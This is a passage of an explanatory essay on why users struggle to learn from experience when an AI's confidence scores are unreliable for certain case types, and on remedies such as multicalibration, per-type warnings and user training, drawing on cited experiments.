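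Agreement with the user's own answer is a much weaker clue to the AI's accuracy than the correct answer is. Suppose a user answers two-option questions before seeing the AI's answer, and is right 75 percent of the time whether or not the AI is. They will agree with the AI on 70 percent of cases where it is 90 percent accurate and on 55 percent where it is 60 percent accurate. An ideal observer who saw only agreement would need about 60 high-scoring minority cases, instead of the 10 needed with correct answers. A user who could only guess would agree half the time either way, and so would learn nothing from agreement.

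### When users see only some outcomes

Partial feedback can mislead if the known outcomes aren't typical. In hiring, the classic example, an employer sees how the people it hired perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If 80 percent of all applicants would have succeeded, even a worthless hiring test will look good, because 80 percent of the people hired will succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, connect such persistent confidence with a tendency to ignore events that don't occur and a failure to look for evidence against one's beliefs.

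Users of AI often create a similar problem by checking only the answers they doubt. In the 2,000-case example, someone who checks only answers with a score of 60 percent will find that the AI is right 60 percent of the time on both minority and ordinary questions. All the evidence of a problem is in the high-scoring answers, which this user never checks, so no amount of experience will reveal it.

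In the altered version of the example, the AI is equally accurate on both types overall. Among its low-scoring answers, however, it is right on 75 percent of minority questions and 58 percent of ordinary ones. A user with the same habit would wrongly conclude that the AI is better on minority questions, where its high scores are less trustworthy.

People may also remember a case without feedback as though the outcome they expected had occurred. Psychologists call this constructivist coding, and Rich and Gureckis (2015) cite evidence for it in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. Suppose a user learns the outcome of 25 out of 100 high-scoring minority questions. On average, the AI got 15 of those right and 10 wrong. If the user remembers the other 75 as right, the AI seems to have got 90 percent right, as the score implied.

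People also learn less from late feedback. In an experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, accuracy was 74 percent with deferred feedback and 82 percent with immediate feedback, and deferral also reduced accuracy for categories that depended on a conjunction of features. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers excluded 17 people with deferred feedback and only 3 with immediate feedback for failing to reach a minimum standard.

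Even prompt feedback only helps if people pay attention to it. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback during category learning*, examined eye movements from six experimental datasets and found that learners skipped the feedback more often as they went on. They looked at it longer after errors, but a user who has stopped looking at the feedback won't know that there was an error.

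### Considering the right feature

Einhorn and Hogarth describe Berndt Brehmer's argument that learning from experience is harder than learning in a laboratory because people outside the laboratory may not know what there is to learn, or even that there is anything to learn. A participant in a flu experiment knows that the symptoms on the screen might matter, but a lawyer using an AI may never wonder whether a document's age affects how far to trust the AI's confidence score.

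Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an unreliable case type exists, and that each of 20 features is equally likely to mark it. The odds that the right feature marks an unreliable type, against there being no such type, then start at 1 to 20. Raising them to 20 to 1 requires evidence that favors the feature by 400 to 1. At .31 per case, this takes about 19 high-scoring minority cases, or about 385 decisions. If the user learns the outcome of only a random quarter of cases, it takes about 1,540 decisions.

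These are also averages for an ideal observer, who keeps a tally for all 20 features at once. Increasing the number of features to 1,000 would only raise this observer's total from 385 decisions to about 640. A user who tests features one at a time needs much longer. If every feature marks a tenth of cases, dismissing a wrong one at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 265 decisions. On average, the user will test nine or ten wrong features before the right one, so the whole search takes about 2,700 decisions, and it fails if the user never thinks of the right feature.

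The user also has little reason to look for an unreliable type of question. Suppose they are right 75 percent of the time on every type of question when working alone. If they ignore the type, they should accept the AI's answer when its score is 90 percent and use their own when it is 60 percent. They then get 900 of the high-scoring questions and 750 of the low-scoring ones right, for a total of 1,650 out of 2,000. A user who also knew to answer the high-scoring minority questions alone would get 75 of those 100 right instead of 60, for a total of 1,665, which is only 15 more.

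The user who never notices therefore gets 15 fewer correct answers in 2,000. Chance alone would typically shift the total by about 16, so the user's overall results wouldn't reveal the loss. The loss may matter much more to the people whose cases are in the minority type, because 40 percent of decisions on their high-scoring cases are wrong when it could be 25 percent.

### Learning what the feature changes

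A user who suspects the right feature still has to learn how it interacts with the AI's confidence, and people tend to underuse combinations of cues even after hundreds of trials. The assembly-line game is another reason to doubt that experience is enough, because workers made the best choice only about half the time when the AI's errors fell on both sides of the boundary.

Counting only errors can mislead users about which type of question is less reliable, because most of the AI's confident errors in the 2,000-case example are on ordinary questions. To see that the minority type has the higher error rate, users must also remember the cases the AI got right. They may not do this naturally. Einhorn and Hogarth report that in William Estes's experiments with simulated opinion polls, people remembered how often an outcome had occurred rather than its probability.

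A user who notices the problem with high scores may still mistake the slope difference for a level difference. If they assume that the 33-point gap in accuracy at a score of 90 percent also holds at 60 percent, they will expect only 27 percent of low-scoring minority answers to be right, when 60 percent are. An ideal observer could rule out this assumption at odds of 20 to 1 after about 12 low-scoring minority cases, which would take about 245 decisions to encounter. The same decisions can reveal the problem with high scores, as long as the user finds out whether the AI was right at both high and low scores.

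How much people learn from each outcome is uncertain. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their experiment on carry-over between tasks, in which people estimated the AI's accuracy after every answer. The estimate didn't change in 67 percent of the 7,200 trials. When it did change, it moved almost as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, but looking only at those trials overstates how responsive people are.

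People may learn something without changing their estimate, because they may round their answers or wait until several small changes add up. Estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected, so a mistake should be more memorable when the AI was confident. But a user can't tell from a single mistake on a legal question whether the cause was the subject, the question's length or bad luck.

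### Avoiding the cases that would correct a mistake

A first impression can also stop people from collecting the evidence they need. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term "learning trap" for a false belief that survives extensive experience. The simplest kind is the hot stove effect. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back and so never find out that it is good, whereas someone who has one good meal at a bad restaurant will probably return and discover the mistake.

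Rich and Gureckis showed that a similar trap can hide an interaction. In their task, as described in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), participants played a beekeeper who could approach or avoid cartoon bees with four features, such as number of legs and body pattern. A quarter of the bees were dangerous, and two of the features together identified them exactly. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one lost 3, and avoiding a bee earned nothing.

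Suppose the dangerous bees are the ones with both six legs and stripes. A learner who gets stung a few times may blame the six legs and avoid all six-legged bees. Half of those are friendly, but a learner who sees outcomes only after approaching will never find out. Fewer than 25 percent of people who got feedback only when they approached learned the two-feature rule, while most people who saw every outcome did.

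The 2015 paper by Rich and Gureckis suggests why. They simulated the task using a version of ALCOVE, the model that stores past cases and learns which features to attend to. The model fell into the trap when it received outcomes only for the bees it approached, but not when it received the same number of outcomes for randomly chosen bees. The trap also disappeared when Rich and Gureckis switched off the model's ability to shift attention. So the problem came from narrow attention combined with missing outcomes for the bees that could have broadened it.

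They also tested 101 people on 64 trials. In a final test, those who had seen every outcome made the right choice 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for those who had seen outcomes only after approaching. When asked which features had been useful, 40 percent of the first group and 23 percent of the second picked the correct pair. Most people who saw every outcome therefore didn't identify the right features, even though there were only four features and the rule had no exceptions.

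The basic finding is solid. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two successful replications of the 2018 study. But not everyone falls into the trap. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) used bees with only three features. Among people who met the bees in an ordinary random sequence and saw outcomes only after approaching, 48 percent were using the two-feature rule at the end and 21 percent a one-feature rule. With full feedback, the figures were 72 and 5 percent.

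Early experience affected which rule people learned. When one feature seemed sufficient for the first 24 bees, 43 percent of people with limited feedback ended up with a one-feature rule. Similarly, a user whose first few legal questions go badly might decide not to trust the AI on law at all, when the problem is with old legal documents.

The trap was also weaker when most bees were dangerous. Li and colleagues found that, with limited feedback, people in this version had eight times the odds of using the two-feature rule rather than a one-feature rule by the final test. They suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention. A simpler explanation may be that when most bees are dangerous, a one-feature rule leads people to approach too many of them, and every mistaken approach produces feedback. When most are friendly, the same kind of rule leads people to avoid too many, and they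 get no feedback on those mistakes.

If users learn the outcome only when they accept an AI's answer, they will correct excessive trust but may not correct excessive distrust. If they learn it only when they check an answer, they will check the cases they distrust, and misplaced trust in the others can last indefinitely. Users who always see both the AI's answer and the correct one avoid both problems, even when they choose to ignore the AI.

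Adults don't always fall into such traps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports three studies in which preschool and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure better. Adults may do worse partly because they focus on immediate rewards. That focus can be sensible, since a professional who accepts answers they expect to be wrong just to learn from them may harm someone.

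### The case for experience

People may still be able to learn from experience which case types are unreliable. Many of these types have obvious names, such as "questions in Tamil", and experiments on knowledge partitioning suggest that some people will learn a separate rule for each label without instruction.

Prior knowledge can shorten the search. In the example with 20 possible features, an ideal observer who starts with half of their suspicion on the right feature would need about 237 decisions instead of 385. Starting with half of it on a wrong feature adds comparatively little, raising the number to about 426. A wrong hunch may delay real users more, because they may stop noticing everything else.

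An unreliable case type is even easier to detect when the AI errs on it more often. If the AI were right on only 20 percent of high-scoring minority questions, the observer would need about 90 decisions to detect the problem, even with 20 possible features to consider. People learned simple error boundaries in the assembly-line game, where the AI was always wrong on one side of the boundary.

The effect of long practice is harder to judge, because most of the experiments lasted less than about an hour, while professionals may use the same system for years and could easily make several thousand decisions with it. But more practice doesn't help if users never learn the outcomes or nobody considers the relevant features, and an update to the AI can make part of a user's experience obsolete.

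Users can also learn from each other. Ten colleagues who pooled their cases could collect the 1,540 decisions in the example after 154 each. They would have to share the outcomes and details of each case, not just their general impressions. Watching what a colleague does may not be enough. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, let trapped learners observe a partner who was using the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most stayed trapped, mainly because they had trouble working out the partner's rule from the partner's choices. A colleague who says "its scores mean nothing on handwritten forms" spares others from having to infer the rule.

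### When discovery is likely

The table shows how much each condition matters to an ideal observer. The first row is the 2,000-case example with 20 possible features and every outcome known. Each other row changes one condition.

| Condition | Average number of decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 possible features, all outcomes known | 385 |
| The user suspects only the right feature | 190 |
| The AI is right on 20% of the type's high-scoring answers | 90 |
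| The AI is right on 75% of them | 1,300 |
| The user learns a random quarter of outcomes | 1,540 |
| The type makes up 1% of cases | 3,850 |
| The user checks only low-scoring answers | Never |
| The right feature is not among the 20 | Never |

A user is likely to discover an unreliable case type from experience alone when the type is common and already has a name, the AI's confident answers on it are often wrong, and the user soon learns whether both accepted and rejected answers were correct. A translator who reads both languages could meet all these conditions within weeks.

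Unaided experience is unlikely to reveal an unreliable case type when the type is rare or has no obvious label, or when the AI is only somewhat less reliable on it. It is also unlikely to do so when confident answers go unchecked, however long the user has worked with the system. A clinician who accepts an AI's confident diagnoses and seldom hears what happened to the patients could use it for years without learning which of those diagnoses to doubt.

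## Ways to remove or reveal the dependence on case type

A developer can adjust an AI's confidence score so that it means the same thing for every type of case, or leave the score alone and teach users where it is unreliable. Adjusting the score is safer if the developer has enough data on the unreliable type, because users then don't have to learn how the score's reliability depends on case type. Telling or training users has helped in some experiments and made no difference in others.

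### Correcting the score for each type

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. In its example, a bank's software assigns everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a mortgage. That number may be right for the community on average, but it hurts the members who would repay.

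The definition starts with one group of cases, S, and a small tolerance, α. Scores are α-calibrated on S if, for every score v,

|v − accuracy among the cases in S with a score of v| ≤ α

Accuracy here means the true chance of a correct answer, averaged over those cases. The rule allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of the group, because some scores may occur too rarely to check. Scores are α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if they are α-calibrated on every group in it, and the groups can overlap.

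An algorithm can correct scores that fail this test. It finds a group and a score where accuracy differs from the score by more than α, changes the score of those cases to match their accuracy, and repeats this until no such mismatches remain.

In the 2,000-case example, the AI gets 60 percent of minority questions right whether its score is 90 or 60 percent. Suppose the collection contains two groups, "all questions" and "minority type", and the tolerance is 2 percentage points.

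| Group checked | Score | Correct answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 90% | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | None |
| All questions | 60% | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | None |
| Minority type | 90% | 60 of 100 (60%) | Lower these scores to 60% |
| Minority type | 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | None |
| All questions, again | 90% | 840 of 900 (93.3%) | Raise these scores to 93.3% |
| All questions, again | 60% | 660 of 1,100 (60%) | None |

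After the algorithm lowers the minority scores, 90 percent is too low for the questions that still have that score, so the algorithm has to repeat its checks.

Users can now read every score correctly without knowing that the case types exist. If they accept answers with a score of at least 80 percent, 6.7 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, down from 10 percent. The type and the score are now combined into a single cue, and people in the laboratory experiments generally used single cues better than combinations.

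The repeated checks must eventually stop, because every correction has a minimum size and reduces the total squared difference between the scores and the true probabilities, which can't fall below zero. The reduction is the number of cases times the square of the change. Here it is 100 × .3² = 9 for the first correction and 900 × .033² ≈ 1 for the second.

For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy little or not at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any set of predictions has a multicalibrated version whose average squared error is at most slightly higher, and that large corrections make the predictions more accurate. In the example, the score also separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with its overall AUROC rising from 70 to 72 percent.

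### Why checking the group average isn't enough

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, which requires only that the average score in each group match the group's accuracy. Meeting this standard would correct a difference in level but not a difference in slope.

The average score on minority questions is 75 percent and the AI's accuracy on them is 60 percent, so a correction based on averages would subtract 15 points from every minority score. Scores of 90 and 60 percent would become 75 and 45 percent, although the AI is right 60 percent of the time at both scores.

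In the altered example, the AI gets 75 percent of minority questions right at both scores. Its average score on those questions already equals its accuracy, so the weaker standard would require no correction. Multicalibration would change both scores to 75 percent, lowering the score on half of the questions and raising it on the other half.

### What the correction costs

After the correction, all 200 minority questions in the original example have a score of 60 percent, so someone who checks every answer with a score below 80 percent must now check all 200 instead of 100.

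The correction loses no information here, but a uniform score may hide a difference that better data would reveal, as in the mortgage example. Suppose the AI gets 90 percent of typed minority questions right and 30 percent of handwritten ones, with 100 of each. A score of 60 percent is calibrated for the minority type as a whole but wrong for every question in it. If the developer adds "handwritten minority questions" to the collection of groups, the algorithm will separate the handwritten questions from the typed ones.

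Every added group needs data. With 100 high-scoring minority questions, the margin of error on their accuracy is about 10 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 370 such questions, which would take about 7,400 decisions to collect. A developer can get them sooner by deliberately collecting minority questions.

For the full algorithm, the number of labelled cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove to be sufficient grows in proportion to

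log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. If the smallest group is ten times rarer, the guarantee needs about 32 times as many cases. Halving the tolerance needs about 45 times as many. These figures describe what is enough in the worst case, so a real system may need far less.

A correction could also confuse experienced users. Those who had learned to discount high scores on minority questions might keep doing so after the developer lowered the scores. The developer should therefore announce the change, even though new users don't need to know about it.

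### Calibrating to the user's own confidence

The kind of case that matters may depend on the user as well as the question. As described earlier, a score can be calibrated overall but still not rise with the true probability among cases the user feels equally sure about. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose a property called human alignment to prevent this. Their score is the AI's probability that something is true, such as that a patient would benefit from a treatment.

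Take two cases where both the AI and the doctor are at least as confident of a benefit in the second as in the first. The score is α-aligned if the true chance of a benefit is never more than α lower in the second case than in the first, again with some allowance for rare cases. A doctor can then sensibly take higher confidence, from either source, as a stronger reason to treat.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that alignment follows from multicalibration when the groups are levels of the user's confidence. If the score is within α/2 of the true probability at every level, then for a lower score b₁ and a higher score b₂,

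true probability at b₁ ≤ b₁ + α/2 ≤ b₂ + α/2 ≤ true probability at b₂ + α

So a higher score can't go with a true probability more than α lower, whatever the user's confidence was in each case.

They also proved that, with an aligned score, a user who always trusts higher confidence more can make nearly optimal decisions. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this user can come within 2.5α of the best possible use of both kinds of confidence, which is within 5 percentage points of accuracy when α = .02.

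The practical drawbacks of this version are that the user has to state a confidence level before seeing the score, and the AI has to use that level to adjust the score. If the adjustment were perfect, the user's stated confidence would add no information beyond the adjusted score, and the best decision would be to follow that score alone. The user would still contribute information that the AI lacks.

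Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in existing data from 471 people who made 15,063 predictions with an AI's help. The four tasks were dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. The score was almost perfectly aligned on the city task, which was also the only one where people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone. But the tasks differ in many ways, so this comparison can't establish that alignment was the cause.

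Their 2025 card game was a better test. Players guessed a card's colour with an AI's help. They saw 21 of the 65 cards in the pile and stated their own confidence before seeing the AI's. They gained a point, worth 12 pence, for each correct final guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

The researchers misled one group by biasing which cards were visible. When red was more likely than the AI's score implied, they made the odds of a visible card being black four times as high as in a fair sample. When red was less likely, they favored red cards by the same factor.

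Another group of about 100 people saw equally biased cards but received corrected scores. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez made the correction using data from 302 other players. They split the rounds by the player's confidence, sorted each set into equal-sized bins by the AI's score, and replaced the scores in each bin with the share of cards in that bin that were red. This simple method works when groups don't overlap.

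| Alignment error | Biased cards, original score | Biased cards, corrected score | Fair sample of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | .20 | .12 | .06 |
| Average | .0069 | .0024 | .0003 |

The correction removed about two thirds of the average alignment error but improved decisions only slightly. Players were an estimated 2 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess, whether or not they had started with it. The odds that the improvement was real were more than 100 to 1 for players who had started with the best guess, but only 2.6 to 1 for those who hadn't.

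That gain is small compared with the gap in correcting poor first guesses, where the misled group trailed players who saw a fair sample by at least 15 points. But those players also had better evidence of their own, so correcting the score could not be expected to close the whole gap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that finer bins or more calibration data would help. The experiment shows that a correction can work with real people, but the benefit may be small even when the score improves a lot.

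### Telling users where the AI fails

Developers often know about a weakness before they can repair it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who needs to know for which diseases and groups of patients an AI predicts well. The simplest way to provide this information is to tell the doctor directly.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such statements with 225 people. Each person did one of three tasks: labelling satellite images, naming birds or spotting fake hotel reviews. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and a warning whenever a case belonged to one of two types the AI handled poorly. A typical warning gave the AI's accuracy on "this type of instance".

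Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 cases of one weak type, and 1 of the 5 cases of the other.

| Task | Type with 40% accuracy | Type with 20% accuracy | Effect of warnings on these types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker | Higher accuracy on woodpeckers only |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
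| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | No significant difference |

A warning worked as intended for the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without the AI, but did worse when they saw its mostly wrong answers. Their accuracy recovered when they were also given the warning.

People got about 90 percent of the satellite images right on their own, and they noticed and corrected the AI's errors without a warning. Warned users started out more accurate, but the others seem to have caught up by the end, so the warning may only have saved the warned users some learning.

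The result for reviews is harder to explain. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that users didn't know what to do with the warning because they couldn't recognise fake reviews themselves. People working alone were right only 56 percent of the time. However, a review is either genuine or fake, and the AI was right only 20 percent of the time on reviews with many exclamation marks, so anyone who reversed its answers on those reviews would have been right 80 percent of the time. People evidently didn't do this consistently, much as many users failed to learn the reversed confidence score in the experiment by Li and Steyvers.

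Cabrera and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their further claim that warnings about weak types make people rely more on the AI elsewhere, because its errors seem confined to a few predictable places. On ordinary cases, both groups with the AI were more accurate than people working alone, but the researchers report no significant difference between users with and without warnings. People given warnings were also not significantly more accurate overall than the AI alone in any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

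These warnings gave one accuracy figure for each type, which can show that types differ in average accuracy but not in how accuracy changes with the score. For the 2,000-case example, a useful warning would have to read something like "On this type of question, answers with a score of 90 percent are right 60 percent of the time." The 60 percent is the multicalibrated score, and showing it in place of the 90 percent would be easier for the user.

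The warnings also appeared automatically on the right cases. Users who read a warning once in a manual would have to remember it and recognise the case type themselves.

### Teaching with chosen examples

Training can give users practice at recognising types of case. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used an algorithm to choose examples that would teach people where to rely on an AI. The algorithm models a learner who applies the lesson of each example to similar cases, and picks, one at a time, the example that would most improve that learner's decisions.

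The researchers tested this on questions about Wikipedia passages, using a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people each worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two similar passages on which they should treat the AI differently, and wrote down a lesson, for example that the AI was bad at questions about football.

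In this group, 25 of 50 people wrote accurate lessons. Only 14 of 50 did so in a second group, which saw no comparison passages and whose examples came from an existing method that didn't take the user's abilities into account. So better teaching helped more people find the error boundary, although many still missed it. Some wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians.

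Everyone then got 15 new questions without feedback, with their own lessons on the screen. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

| Group | Overall score | Score on questions handed to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taught, accurate lessons | 62.8 | 53.4 |
| Taught, inaccurate lessons | 53.5 | 50.0 |
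| Everyone taught | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| Not taught, but saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Teaching produced no overall advantage, but the comparison group was hard to beat because people without training could inspect the AI's answer before using it. The 9-point gap between people who wrote accurate lessons and those who wrote inaccurate ones suggests that accurate lessons may help, but the people who wrote better lessons may also have been better at the task.

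The last column is more discouraging, because people with accurate lessons scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI, not much better than the 46.7 that the AI scored on all the questions. The AI was perfect on its good topics, so they would have scored close to 100 if they had followed their lessons exactly. They knew the rule but often failed to apply it, as did people who read descriptions of advisers in the study by Zonca and colleagues.

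### Teaching rules that software has found

Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, no longer asked people to work out the lessons for themselves. Their software represents each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. It searches for regions where users rely on the AI too much or too little, selects the one that would most improve their decisions, and repeats this until it has enough regions.

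A language model then describes each region, starting from 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it. The software looks for cases that the description fits wrongly, adds them to the examples, and prompts the model for a better description. In one example, the software found a busy street that the description "the highway during the night" didn't exclude, and the model changed the description to "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

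The researchers tested the method by asking people whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Each group had 50 people, and everyone first saw a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's help, no training | 77.2% |
| Training on the regions, with descriptions | 82.6% |
| Training on regions from an older method, without descriptions | 80.4% |
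| No training, but advice on each case | 81.4% |
| Training with descriptions, plus advice on each case | 79.9% |

Only the training with descriptions was significantly better than no training (p = .042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Its advantage over the other kinds of help is too small to show that the descriptions caused the improvement.

On multiple-choice exam questions, the same kind of training had no effect: accuracy was 74.4 percent with it and 75.0 percent without it. Advice on each case may have done harm. Accuracy with advice alone was 69.8 percent, but this difference wasn't significant after correction. Mozannar and colleagues point out that explanations from the AI, GPT-3.5, often contained hedges, so people could already see when to be careful. The AI was also 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so they had less to gain from knowing when to ignore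 it.

### Feedback sorted by type

A simpler aid would be to show users how often the AI has been right on this type of case at this score. In the 2,000-case example, the screen would show "60 of 100" for high-scoring minority questions and "840 of 900" for high-scoring ordinary ones. Users wouldn't have to remember both correct answers and errors, and they would see each combination of type and score as one piece of information.

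There seems to be no published test of such a tally. Biswas and colleagues gave participants feedback on three separate tasks, but showed the correct answer, the participant's answer and the AI's answer for one trial at a time. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), in which people made 40 predictions with an AI that was 80 percent accurate, is closer to such a test. It describes an AI that can report its accuracy on similar individuals as well as on the current one. This avoids the need for named types, but the user sees a finished estimate and not the results behind it.

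### Groups that nobody has listed

One objection to all these remedies is that nobody can list every unreliable type in advance. A developer who corrects the confidence score for each language may never think to correct it for handwritten forms.

Multicalibration can cover every group that a certain kind of rule can define, without anyone naming each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of every combination of values for four features, which makes about 63 million groups if there are 100 yes-or-no features. The amount of data their guarantee requires grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so covering all 63 million takes about four times as much data as covering 100 groups of the same size.

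Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the basic algorithm checks the groups one by one. Going from 100 groups to 63 million multiplies the work by more than 600,000. Faster methods exist for some kinds of rule, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that in general the task is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

Searching so many groups also turns up some that look unreliable by chance. If a developer tested 1,000 perfectly calibrated groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 would fail. The developer can check suspicious groups on fresh data, as Modenesi and colleagues did with medical predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use a technique from data privacy that limits how much any single case can affect the result, so that the corrections also hold for new cases.

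Methods that search for weak groups directly are faster but don't find the true boundaries reliably. Mozannar and colleagues tested their software and three alternatives on artificial data, where they had decided which kinds of case the AI and the user would get wrong. They rated how closely each method's groups matched the true ones, on a scale where random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. None of the four methods scored above .17 on any of three datasets, or above .05 on the road images.

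A region can be useful without matching a true group. Mozannar and colleagues report that, in tests on real data, a user who followed their software's rules exactly would have made fewer errors than either the person or the AI alone. But a region that cuts across the true groups is hard to describe accurately, and a user who learns an inaccurate description will apply the rule to the wrong cases.

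The objection is therefore more serious for training users than for correcting the score. Users need a description of the region that is short enough to remember, but software can lower the score for an unnamed region as long as it can recognise new cases that fall inside it.

Neither approach can find a group defined by information missing from the data. If an AI's confidence is unreliable for patients who don't take their prescribed medicine, and no record shows who they are, the software can't correct the score for them. A doctor who knows the patient might notice the problem, and asking for the doctor's own confidence first could bring some of that knowledge into the score.
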